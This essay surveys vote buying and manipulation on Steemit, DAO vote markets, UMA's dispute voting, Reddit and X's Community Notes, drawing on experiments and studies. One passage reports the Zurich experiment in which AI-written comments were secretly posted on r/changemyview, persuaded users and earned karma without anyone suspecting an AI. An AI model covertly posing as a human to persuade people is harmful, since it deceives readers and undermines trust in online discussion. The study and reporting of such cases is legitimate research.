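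|---|---|---|
| Free downvotes | Lower, because bought posts are more likely to lose their rewards | Lower if people fear downvotes |
| Authors' share cut from 75% to 50% | Lower, because buyers get less for their money | Less reason to post, more reason to vote |
| Less for posts under 20 STEEM, more for those above | Unclear: small purchases pay less, but getting past 20 STEEM pays more | Lower among people with small audiences |
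| Part of the reward pool moved to a development fund | Lower, because there is less to win | Lower, for the same reason |

The new split could explain much of the fall in payments to bots. Suppose a bought vote adds one coin to a post's reward. The author used to get 0.75 of it and now gets 0.50, so the most an author could sensibly pay for the vote fell by a third. Total payments could drop even if people bought just as many votes. Instead of selling their votes, sellers could also use their stake to vote for other people's posts, which now earned them up to 0.50 rather than 0.25.

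Some sellers changed their own terms as well. Smartsteem's *The Future*, a vote-selling service's post about the upgrade, said that it would raise its minimum purchase because of the new formula. That would have eliminated some small payments whether or not anyone used the free downvotes. The same post mentions another change, which shortened the penalty period for early votes from 15 minutes to 5. (Steemit had already cut it from 30.)

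Bot owners also faced public pressure. Three days before the upgrade, The Steem News (2019) reported that one of Steem's elected operators had told them to stop promoting poor posts by the day of the upgrade, or he would campaign against their businesses and the people who lent them voting power. He and another operator, who co-owned a website listing vote-selling services, said they expected every service on the list to use its votes responsibly. If this pressure worked, we would expect a sudden fall in bot voting.

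The new formula could also explain the fall in human activity. Users who replied to Steemit's announcements said that most people's posts earned far less than 20 STEEM, and several predicted that the formula would drive small users away. One argued that it would make bots more necessary, because few people could get past 20 STEEM without them. If he was right, the formula encouraged vote buying while the downvote pool discouraged it, and the pool's true effect on vote buying was larger than the estimate.

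The increase in mutual downvoting is easier to attribute to the pool, since nothing else in the upgrade reduced what users gave up to downvote. But it may partly reflect a general increase in downvoting, because when everyone downvotes more, more pairs of users will downvote each other by chance. Since a downvote's strength depends on stake, the pool gave most of the policing power to large holders, including those who profited from lending to bots.

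Li and colleagues' study is fairly good evidence that the upgrade and the campaign together reduced vote buying. It's weaker evidence that the free downvotes in particular did so. A cleaner test would have given free downvotes to only some users, or introduced them a few months before or after the other changes.

### Stake that stayed with the bots

Large holders had little reason to take back their voting power when sales fell, which may be why delegation didn't change. A bot could use that power to vote for posts in the ordinary way and share the curation rewards with the holders. Those rewards had just doubled as a proportion of each post's total reward.

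Delegation to bots was still common years later. *Checking in on STEEM's delegation bot holdings* (2025), a count by a Steemit user, found that accounts he classed as delegation bots owned 4.49% of all Steem Power in February 2025 but controlled 37.6% of it. The classification is again one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, these accounts voted with about eight times as much stake as they owned.

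UPEX (2026), a voting service on Steem, pays people who lend it Steem Power. In May 2026 it held about 3.1 million Steem Power. Its largest listed lender had supplied about 300,000 and received a bonus of 33 STEEM a day, or about 4% a year. UPEX also gave each lender a "voting percent" proportional to the size of the loan, up to a maximum of 100. This suggests that lenders received votes as well as interest, and that larger loans brought stronger votes.

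### Whether bots drove people away

Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform*, found that more bot activity on Steemit went along with more human activity, though the link weakened as a post collected more votes. They used a panel vector autoregression, which relates each group's activity to the past activity of both groups and so can check whether human activity tends to rise after bot activity does.

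The fact that bots voted first doesn't prove that they caused the later votes. They voted within seconds, but may have picked posts that people were going to like anyway. Steemit's payment formula also gave people a reason to follow a bot, since a post that already had a strong vote was more likely to reach the top of the list and attract further votes. More activity also doesn't mean better judgement. If a hundred people vote for a post because a bot did, their votes add almost no information about the post.

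Delkhosh and colleagues also used regression discontinuity in time to study changes in financial rewards, and found that these significantly affected the behaviour of both humans and bots. This is another reason to think the new reward split mattered in August 2019. It also fits with bot and human votes falling at the same time, since both groups were responding to the same payments. If bots had been encouraging human activity, removing some of them would have reduced it further.

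### Elections and the takeover of Steem

Steem's users elect 21 operators, called witnesses, who run the blockchain and decide on changes to its rules. Votes in these elections also count in proportion to stake. A proposal needs the approval of 17 witnesses, so five can block it.

Li and Palanisamy looked at the vote totals at the end of August 2018. The most powerful voter had $19.8 million of stake behind each vote, all of it from another user who had chosen this voter as a proxy. The second most powerful was a cryptocurrency exchange with $12.1 million. Of the 20 leading witnesses, 19 had votes from at least two of the top three voters. This overlap suggests control by a few people, though the big voters may have supported candidates who were popular with everyone.

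A recount can distinguish between the two explanations. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, reconstructed daily elections on Steem and two other blockchains, EOSIO and TRON, from August 2018 to July 2020. For each voter, they removed that voter's votes and worked out who would have won. Up to February 2020, the most influential voter on any of the three blockchains decided at most about 20% of the seats. On Steem that is about four seats, one fewer than the number needed to block a proposal.

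In March 2020 the figure for Steem jumped to nearly 100%. The month before, Justin Sun, the founder of TRON, had bought the company behind Steemit. The purchase included about 65 million STEEM that the company's founders had mined at launch, before most people knew the blockchain was running. Many users feared that Sun would use these coins to take control and move everything to TRON. The witnesses responded with a software change that froze the coins, so Sun could not vote with them or sell them.

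On 2 March, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up STEEM they held for customers and voted for Sun's candidates. According to Li and colleagues, the takeover was complete in less than an hour. The new witnesses unfroze Sun's coins, and he used them to keep his candidates in office. Buterin had warned the year before that exchanges could vote with their customers' deposits. The customers still owned the coins and would lose money if the price fell, but the exchanges decided how to vote.

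The 13-week lock didn't prevent this. Locking the coins was a burden, but it fell partly on customers, including some who opposed the takeover and whose coins helped to elect Sun's witnesses. Binance soon announced that it would begin withdrawing its coins, but it could get back only a thirteenth of them each week.

Steem's election rules made a total takeover easier. Each user can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote counts with the user's full stake. If one holder has 51 coins and everybody else together has 49, the holder can give 51 votes to each of 20 candidates and win all 20 seats. TRON makes voters divide their stake among the candidates they support. Under that rule, the owners of the 49 coins could concentrate their votes on about ten candidates and win roughly half the seats, though the largest holder would still have more power than anyone else.

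Unused coins also left room for an attack. Li and colleagues measured participation on Steem by the share of all coins that users had locked, which overstates it because people can lock coins without voting. That share was only about 50% before the takeover and rose to about 65% in March 2020. The researchers suggest that the attackers used 15% of all coins, but some of the increase probably came from opponents of the takeover, who also bought and locked coins. By 8 March the opponents had won back half of the 20 leading seats, but Sun's side regained control about a week later.

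On 20 March, Sun's opponents launched Hive, a copy of the Steem blockchain with its existing posts and nearly the same rules. They gave Hive coins to most STEEM holders, but excluded the coins Sun had bought and the accounts that had supported his witnesses. Some of those accounts belonged to ordinary users from Steem's large Korean community. In May, Steem's new witnesses voted to take about 23 million STEEM, worth around $5 million, from 65 accounts. Both sides therefore used their control of the rules to punish people for how they had voted.

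Leaving worked better for Sun's opponents than outvoting him did. Within weeks, Hive's coins were worth about three times as much in total as Steem's. They could leave because anyone could copy Steem's software and records, and enough users were willing to move together. But people who object to how a company weights ratings usually can't take the ratings with them.

### Open markets for votes

By 2025, some platforms openly sold DAO votes. One of them, LobbyFi, lets token holders lend it their votes, sells those votes separately for each proposal, and passes income from the sales to the lenders. DefiLlama reports that it had 18.9 million votes from holders of ARB, the Arbitrum DAO's token. In some sales, the whole block of votes has a fixed price. In others, supporters and opponents of the proposal bid against each other, and LobbyFi votes for whichever side offers more in total. If the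 bids are too low, it abstains.

LobbyFi said it generally charges 1% of the expected gain for proposals that clearly benefit someone. A team asking a DAO for $1 million could rent the block for about $10,000. For other proposals, LobbyFi compares its price with the cost of getting votes another way, such as borrowing tokens. These prices fit the earlier example of cheap bribes, but they don't show how often a purchase changes a result.

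LobbyFi's staff decide which proposals to sell votes on. If they think one is harmful, they can refuse to sell and vote against it. This may prevent some attacks, but it also lets a small private team decide how to use millions of other people's votes.

Event Horizon separates votes from wealth in a different way. A DAO's incentive fund pays token holders a return of about 15% a year for lending Event Horizon their votes. About 200 people hold passes that carry one vote each, and the majority of those who take part decides how the entire block votes. If only nine take part, five can decide the result. This gives people without money a say, but it makes a small group worth bribing. DefiLlama says that Event Horizon could sell its block, though this isn't one of its main functions.

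On Hidden Hand, blockchain projects pay token holders to vote for giving those projects new coins. The platform had handled $35 million in payments. It is designed for this purpose, and the voting results show which projects were willing to pay rather than which ones the voters thought best.

### Token votes on matters of fact

On Polymarket, people bet on questions such as who will win an election, and someone has to decide what happened. Unlike on Steemit, there is often a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. UMA's token holders vote on the disputed ones. They submit their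 votes secretly and reveal them afterwards, and those who voted for the losing answer pay a penalty.

The penalty is meant to encourage honesty, but UMA can only check a vote against the result of the same election. Suppose a voter is sure the answer is yes but thinks there's a 70% chance that no will win. If winners gain one token and losers lose one, voting yes loses 0.4 tokens on average and voting no gains 0.4. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, says the system often works because voters expect each other to choose the obvious truth. That expectation may break down if a very large holder openly backs the wrong answer. The survey's example is a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Secret ballots offer limited protection because a large holder can still announce their vote.

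Some disputes have nothing to do with who holds the tokens, so changing the voters' weights wouldn't solve them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a bet on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners but the market could accept only one.

Concentrated voting power is a problem in the cases that do reach a vote. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a result. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may control these votes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) says that low turnout can also leave a small group in control and that these risks have already appeared on Polymarket.

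UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to force a false result should cost more than an attacker could win. This works best against an outsider who has to buy the tokens. Someone who already owns a large share needs to buy fewer, or none, and can bet on the result before voting on it. Their tokens might lose value, but the winnings from a big enough bet could cover the loss. If an attack does push the price down, the next attacker can buy votes more cheaply.

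## Experiments and observations on Reddit-style voting

Unlike token voting, where people can buy or borrow coins to gain votes, Reddit gives each account one vote, up or down, on any post or comment. An item's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Karma doesn't add weight to a vote, so someone with a million karma moves a score by one point, just like someone who joined yesterday.

The discussion forum LessWrong uses karma to weight votes, so an established member can move a score by several points with one vote. In the weighted loss, this means giving different people different values of wᵢ, while Reddit sets them all to 1. But equally weighted votes can still have very unequal effects, because Reddit uses the score so far to decide which posts people see next.

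### The "hot" ranking

Until 2017 Reddit published most of its code, including the formula behind its default "hot" ranking. For a post with a score s of zero or more, it was:

hot = log₁₀(max(s, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here t is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date in 2005. The logarithm rises by 1 whenever the score grows tenfold, so the first 10 net votes count as much as the next 90. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with a score of 10 ties with one that is 12.5 hours older and has a score of 100.

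A new post starts with a score of 1, from its author's own upvote. Each further upvote lifts the post as if its author had published it later by the amount shown in this table.

| Score before | Score after | Equivalent to posting later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 10 | 11 | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 101 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 20 seconds |

In a community that gets a new post every ten minutes, one upvote keeps a post above the next 22 arrivals if none of them has any votes. Under the formula, a post's first upvote raises its rank as much as being posted almost four hours later would, whether the vote comes after one minute or fifty. But a post without votes keeps sinking as newer ones appear, and if its first vote comes too late, there may be nobody still looking at the post to add a second.

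Reddit no longer publishes the formula, and its current rankings probably also depend on how quickly comments come in.

### Adding one vote at random

An early vote can affect later ones by making an item easier to find. It can also change the score readers see, which may influence how they vote. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this second effect on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. They chose comments at random, gave some an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

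The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, reports that an added upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Added downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Herding varied with the topic and with whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

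That site listed comments by date, so an extra upvote didn't move a comment up the page. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes also affect the order. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked Reddit's newest post every two minutes. It gave the post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same for comments on posts that were rising in popularity.

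| | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score of posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Chance of a post reaching 2,000 | 25% higher | Little or no change |
| Average final score of comments | No significant change | 37% lower |
| Chance of a comment reaching 2,000 | Little change | 47% lower |

The results for posts are strong evidence of herding, because the sample was large (93,019 posts) and the posts that got a vote were picked at random. On Steemit, by contrast, the bots chose which posts to vote for. Most of the 11% average increase came from the few Reddit posts that became popular. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, so the average doesn't show how much a typical post gained.

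Glenski and Weninger expected immediate votes to matter more than delayed ones, but for posts the delay made little difference. This may be because most posts still had hardly any votes after an hour, so under the formula an added upvote raised them nearly as much as it would have at the start. The formula may also help explain why downvotes had a smaller effect on posts. It treats a score of 0 like a score of 1, so a first downvote doesn't lower a post's ranking but cancels the effect of the next upvote.

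The comment results are less reliable. The program was supposed to create three groups of equal size, but 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and only 28,952 got neither. Chance would almost never produce such a large imbalance. The paper also gives the total as 128,316 in one place and 96,486 in another. One group may have lost more comments than another, which would undermine the comparison. If the effect of downvotes is real, reduced visibility probably explains much of it, because Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default and a single downvote could push a comment below that limit.

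Readers may not notice that other people's votes affect them. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their voting.

### Links that nobody noticed

These experiments measured how much an extra vote changed the score, but not whether worse posts outscored better ones. Testing that requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same votes.

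Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts ran experiments with an online music market in which some listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song and others chose without that information. They measured a song's quality by its success among the independent listeners. When they reversed the popularity figures, some songs falsely shown as popular did become popular. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* quotes their conclusion that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Herding may therefore do the most harm among items of middling quality, and many choices between posts, or between two model answers, are likely to involve such items.

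People often submit the same link to Reddit more than once, which gave Eric Gilbert a natural experiment. Of the links that eventually became very popular, Reddit users had overlooked 52% the first time someone submitted them. Quality can't explain all of the difference between a link's first submission and its later success, but luck may not explain the rest either. Nieman Lab reports that Gilbert considered the time of day, the submitter's knowledge of Reddit's communities, and better titles as possible reasons. Most of the later titles shared more than half their words with the original, so if titles mattered, small changes in wording must have been enough.

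*Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (Olson, 2015) found that about 52% of all posts from August 2014 ended with a score of 1 or less. Olson treated this as support for Gilbert, but their figures measure different things and match by coincidence. Many of the posts Olson counted may have deserved to be ignored. Gilbert counted only links that people later liked, so his figure is better evidence that voters overlook good links, though it leaves out good links that nobody submitted again.

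### What 40 cents buys

If one extra vote can change a post's final score, buying a few looks worthwhile. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for $0.02 each. Twenty would cost 40 cents and raise a new post's score from 1 to 21, which under the old formula would lift it as much as posting it 16.5 hours later. The next twenty would cost the same but add the equivalent of only 3.6 hours. The formula's logarithm was presumably meant to stop very popular posts from staying on top forever, but it also means that small purchases give the best value.

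In an account published by The Next Web (2017), the public relations firm Hack PR said it bought upvotes through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to get a newspaper article about its campaign to the top of r/politics, a large Reddit community. It did the same with the coverage that followed, and said that more than 50 media outlets ran the story within days. The firm had a motive to exaggerate its success, and it also sent the link to over 20,000 media contacts, so the bought votes can't be credited with all of the coverage. *Manipulating visibility of political and apolitical threads on Reddit via score boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2019) studies the same kind of manipulation.

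Attackers can also run the accounts themselves. Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts* describes a team that easily got posts to the front page of r/netsec, a computer security community. The team had more trouble in the much busier r/worldnews, where real votes outnumbered its own, but it still pushed one post's score down from 70 to 30. The researchers advised anyone trying to bury a post to start as early as possible, before its score got too high to bring down.

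A vote seller on Reddit needs only accounts, whereas sellers on Steemit needed a large stake, which many rented. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports that Reddit revokes close to two million fake votes a day, but we can't tell how well this works without knowing how many it misses. If Reddit caught half of all fake votes, a buyer who wanted 20 could order 40 for 80 cents.

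### AI accounts that earned karma

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts there. According to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before it was posted.

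The researchers analysed 478 posts, excluding those that were later deleted. About 17% of the basic AI comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of human ones. The figure was 18% when the models also had a guess at the author's age, sex, politics and other traits, and 9% for a model trained on past winning comments. The accounts collected more than 10,000 comment karma, or about nine points for every post they replied to. The researchers wrote that users never suggested that an AI might have written the comments.

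Reddit's software did better than its users at spotting the experiment's accounts. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* says that spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the team created, hiding what they posted from other users. That would leave 13, which is the number of accounts the researchers gave, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that when the experiment became public, Reddit banned all the accounts involved and prepared legal demands against the researchers.

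As far as anyone knows, these accounts got their karma from real people who liked the comments, so it correctly reflected how readers received them. But it was not evidence that a person had written the comments, or that the author was honest or would judge other people's posts well.

Other accounts get karma with much less effort. BotDefense, a volunteer project that tracked bots on Reddit, began in 2019 with a list of 879 accounts, most of them more annoying than harmful. When it closed, its organisers described malicious bots that farmed karma to spam and scam people. Karma doesn't strengthen votes, but it is worth farming because many communities block posts from accounts with too little of it, and an account with a long history looks more trustworthy. Novaknown points out that a company can buy an old account.

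People would gain more from farming karma if accounts with more karma got more votes. Suppose a site gave each account as many votes as the logarithm (base 10) of its karma, to stop veterans from dominating. One account with 10,000 karma would get 4 votes. The same karma spread evenly over 13 accounts would give each about 2.9 votes, or more than 37 in total. As with tokens, making votes directly proportional to karma would remove the gain from splitting but give the most power to whoever had the most. But someone who wants more tokens usually has to buy them from an owner, which drives up the price, while a bot can earn new karma from any reader who likes its comments.

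### Reddit and Digg in 2026

In March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new measures against bots. Permitted bots now carry an "[APP]" label, and accounts that behave suspiciously must show that a human runs them, for example with a passkey or Apple's Face ID. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* says that most users will never have to verify and people may still post text written by AI. Reddit was already removing about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*.

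Such checks should make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, but they wouldn't necessarily have stopped the Zurich experiment. A researcher approved every comment and could have passed a face scan when asked. One person could also pass the check for several accounts, unless the site can tell when the same person comes back.

Digg, an early rival of Reddit, had worse problems. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. The new version opened to the public on January 14, 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), and shut down two months later. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters reported that the company blamed AI agents and automated accounts for undermining its voting system. The chief executive's letter, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, says spammers arrived within hours because links from Digg still helped websites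 in Google's search results. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside services, but this wasn't enough.

Bots may not have been the main reason for the failure. The company also admitted that it hadn't found a product people wanted more than existing sites, and it didn't publish figures on how many votes were fake. But a new site is an easier target because it has fewer real voters. Two hundred bots can influence posts with few votes in a community of 100,000 active voters, but they can decide almost everything in a community of 300. Having few real users and many fake ones would have made both problems worse.

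### Hiding scores and shuffling posts

Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani used this feature to compare 68 matched communities on software development and data science, some with hidden scores and some with visible ones. Because moderators chose the setting, the communities may have differed in other ways even after matching.

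Hiding scores should weaken the kind of herding that Muchnik and his co-authors found, because readers can't react to scores they haven't seen. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier study by Wu and Huberman that supports this. Ratings followed regular patterns on a platform that hid earlier ratings until people had voted, while opinions ended up either neutral or at an extreme on a platform that showed them. Because the study compared different platforms, something else may have contributed to the difference.

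If a site hides the scores but still sorts by them, popular items remain easier to find, and readers can guess that the top items have the most votes. Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains most of the effect they found on posts. If they are right, hiding the scores alone would leave most of that effect in place.

A site could also wait before using votes to rank posts. It would still have to show posts in some order during the wait, and listing the newest first would favour those posted when many people were online. Someone buying votes could also place 20 during the wait and benefit as soon as it ended.

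Showing posts in random order deals with visibility directly. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, summarised by Glenski and Weninger, random order gave the least biased ratings. Ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew. But random order makes people look at a lot of dull posts, which would soon put them off.

A compromise is to show each new post to a small random group, with its score hidden, and then rank it by the share who upvote it. If 30 people see a post that 40% of users would like, it will get 12 upvotes, give or take 3. That's enough to distinguish it from a post that 10% would like, which will get about 3, but not reliably from one that 50% would like. The best posts could then go to a larger group for a more precise estimate.

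Letting only the chosen 30 vote at this stage would also make votes harder to buy, because a buyer could no longer send 20 accounts to a particular post. If 1% of accounts are fake, the group would contain a fake account about a quarter of the time, and rarely more than one. Large platforms could test such a design, but outsiders rarely can. Moehring, who studied rankings in Reddit's largest politics community, notes that platforms are reluctant to share data or run experiments with outside researchers.

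### Raters who judge alone

A paid rater who compares two model answers usually works under conditions much like those of the random group. The rater sees no earlier votes to follow. The developer chooses the pair, so whether an answer gets rated doesn't depend on its popularity or on someone happening to notice it. The order of the two answers might still influence the choice, but the developer can randomise it.

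Having raters work alone doesn't stop them from using several accounts, taking payment for particular answers, or handing the work to an AI. The Zurich experiment suggests that a good track record wouldn't reveal AI use, and a developer who gave more weight to raters with good records would also give more weight to any AI that had earned one. Herding can also return if raters earn more for agreeing with each other. When developers build reward data from Reddit votes, each voter may have seen the post's score and found it through the ranking, so early votes have already influenced later ones before anyone weights the raters.

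## How Community Notes scores a note and how the score can be manipulated

Community Notes contributors attach short notes to posts on X that they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the general public only if its score is high enough. Unlike paid raters, contributors choose which notes to rate. Most raters come across notes while using X normally, so people who follow a post's author are especially likely to rate a note correcting that post.

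When the pilot began in January 2021, at least 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". A large enough group of like-minded people could reach that figure on their own. X also publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so anyone can work out what ratings a note needs. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, say this openness meant they couldn't just add up the votes. They spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, before choosing bridging, which replaced the 84% rule on 28 February 2022.

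### The formula

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then tries to predict the rating that rater u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, iᵤ, is higher for more lenient raters. The rater factor, fᵤ, and the note factor, fₙ, are the rater's and the note's positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note intercept, iₙ, covers whatever the other terms don't account for, and X uses it as the note's score.

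The algorithm finds the scale that best explains who has agreed with whom. This scale is usually political, even though the algorithm is given no information about who is left-wing or right-wing. *Birdwatch* reports that adding a second scale in the pilot cut the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. A second scale might also have picked up differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes in notes, and there is no obvious reason to require agreement across those.

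The algorithm picks the values that make this total as small as possible:

Σ [ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²) ]

The sum runs over all ratings. The first term measures the prediction error, and the others are regularization penalties, which keep the estimates from growing large on little evidence. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. The algorithm therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and gives a note a high intercept only if raters with different viewpoints liked it. The designers wanted the algorithm to be cautious because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

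X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, and labels it "not helpful" if the intercept is −0.08 or lower. It labels notes in between "needs more ratings". A note at the 0.40 threshold has a predicted rating of about 0.74, rather than 0.40, from an average rater in the middle of the scale, because the global mean and the average rater's intercept each add about 0.17 (0.17 + 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.74).

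### Nine raters against one

If the raters' positions are known, scoring a note is like fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each point represents one rater, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's factor, and its height at position zero is the note's intercept.

Suppose nine raters at position −0.5 rate a note 1, and one rater at +0.5 rates it 0. The average rating is 0.9, enough to pass the old 84% rule. If we ignore the penalties and the other intercepts, the fitted line falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, so its height at position zero is only 0.5.

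If another 90 people at −0.5 rate the note 1, the average rises to 0.99 but the line doesn't move. With two camps at equal distances from the centre, the line's height at zero is always halfway between their average ratings, however many people are in each camp. The lone rater at +0.5 has as much influence as all the others combined, entirely because of their position and not because of any record of good judgement.

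The next table again includes the penalties and the other intercepts. Its values are for a note with an average number of ratings, with μ and each rater's intercept set to 0.17.

| Raters at −0.5 | Raters at +0.5 | Helpful ratings | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, all "helpful" | None | 100% | 0.28 |
| 90%, all "helpful" | 10%, all "not helpful" | 90% | 0.19 |
| 90%, all "helpful" | 10%, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.49 |
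| 50%, all "helpful" | 50%, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.57 |

If all of a note's raters come from one camp, even unanimous support isn't enough for X to show it. The penalty is smaller for tilting the line than for raising it, so the algorithm attributes much of the support to the raters' viewpoint. If a tenth of the ratings come from the other camp, those raters decide whether X shows the note.

A group that wants to promote a note needs support from both sides, so bridging resists ordinary vote-stuffing. But this requirement also gives each side something close to a veto, because blocking a note takes only enough "not helpful" votes from the side that is less likely to support it.

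### What changed when bridging replaced majority rule

Before the switch, Twitter surveyed 7,387 users, some of whom saw misleading tweets with notes and some without. According to *Birdwatch*, notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes chosen by matrix factorization made them 41% less likely. Democrats found the matrix factorization notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

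The 41% may be too high, because the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. A second survey, with new notes and 15,935 people, found a reduction of about 26%. That survey may understate the effect of the notes the public sees, because it also included notes that scored too low for X to show them.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines whether the new rule also changed the raters. It compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it. Contributors' estimated positions became less clearly split into two camps, with a measure of that split falling from 0.74 to 0.65. However, the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

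The results were similar for people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers can't explain all of the change. The change might still be due to the programme's growth or to changes in the news, but a banner told raters that majority rule had ended, which makes it more plausible that they were responding to the new rule. Bertani and colleagues also asked independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

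### Most notes never appear

By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and rated them 126.9 million times. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of those ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had helpful status, while 4.0% had not helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* similarly reports that 10.9% of proposed notes are visible.

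Community Notes still covers political claims poorly. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the November midterm elections, and that 13 of the posts had one.

Baxter and colleagues defend the high bar because many proposed notes are poor, and because a correct note that one side considers unfair may inform nobody and reduce trust in other notes. They also say bridging can improve notes on divisive topics, because people who usually disagree tend to approve of a note only when it's accurate.

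This also doesn't help when they can't agree on an accurate note. In December 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, published *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a review of a year of notes. Its analysts checked the 25 notes with the most votes in their data on the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had published only two. The sample is small and the result relies on the analysts' own judgement, but it suggests that some of the unpublished notes were good.

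### Simulated raters who block good notes

To measure how often the algorithm makes mistakes, researchers need to know which notes are helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used simulated notes and raters. Each note had a known helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater had a known leniency and viewpoint. The researchers generated 1.84 million ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to the real data, and ran X's published code on the ratings.

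In most of these tests, the algorithm failed to publish over 40% of the notes that met the standard for publication, even though every rater was honest. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it failed to publish more than 80% of them. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the ones it published did not meet the standard.

A shortage of ratings seems to cause much of the problem. In a smaller test in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Real raters see a tiny fraction of the notes, so the algorithm has to estimate both their viewpoints and the notes' quality from very few ratings.

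Many of the mistakes were also small. Under mild conditions with no dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. A reader would hardly notice the difference between notes with true scores of 0.38 and 0.42, though it might matter to the author of a rejected note.

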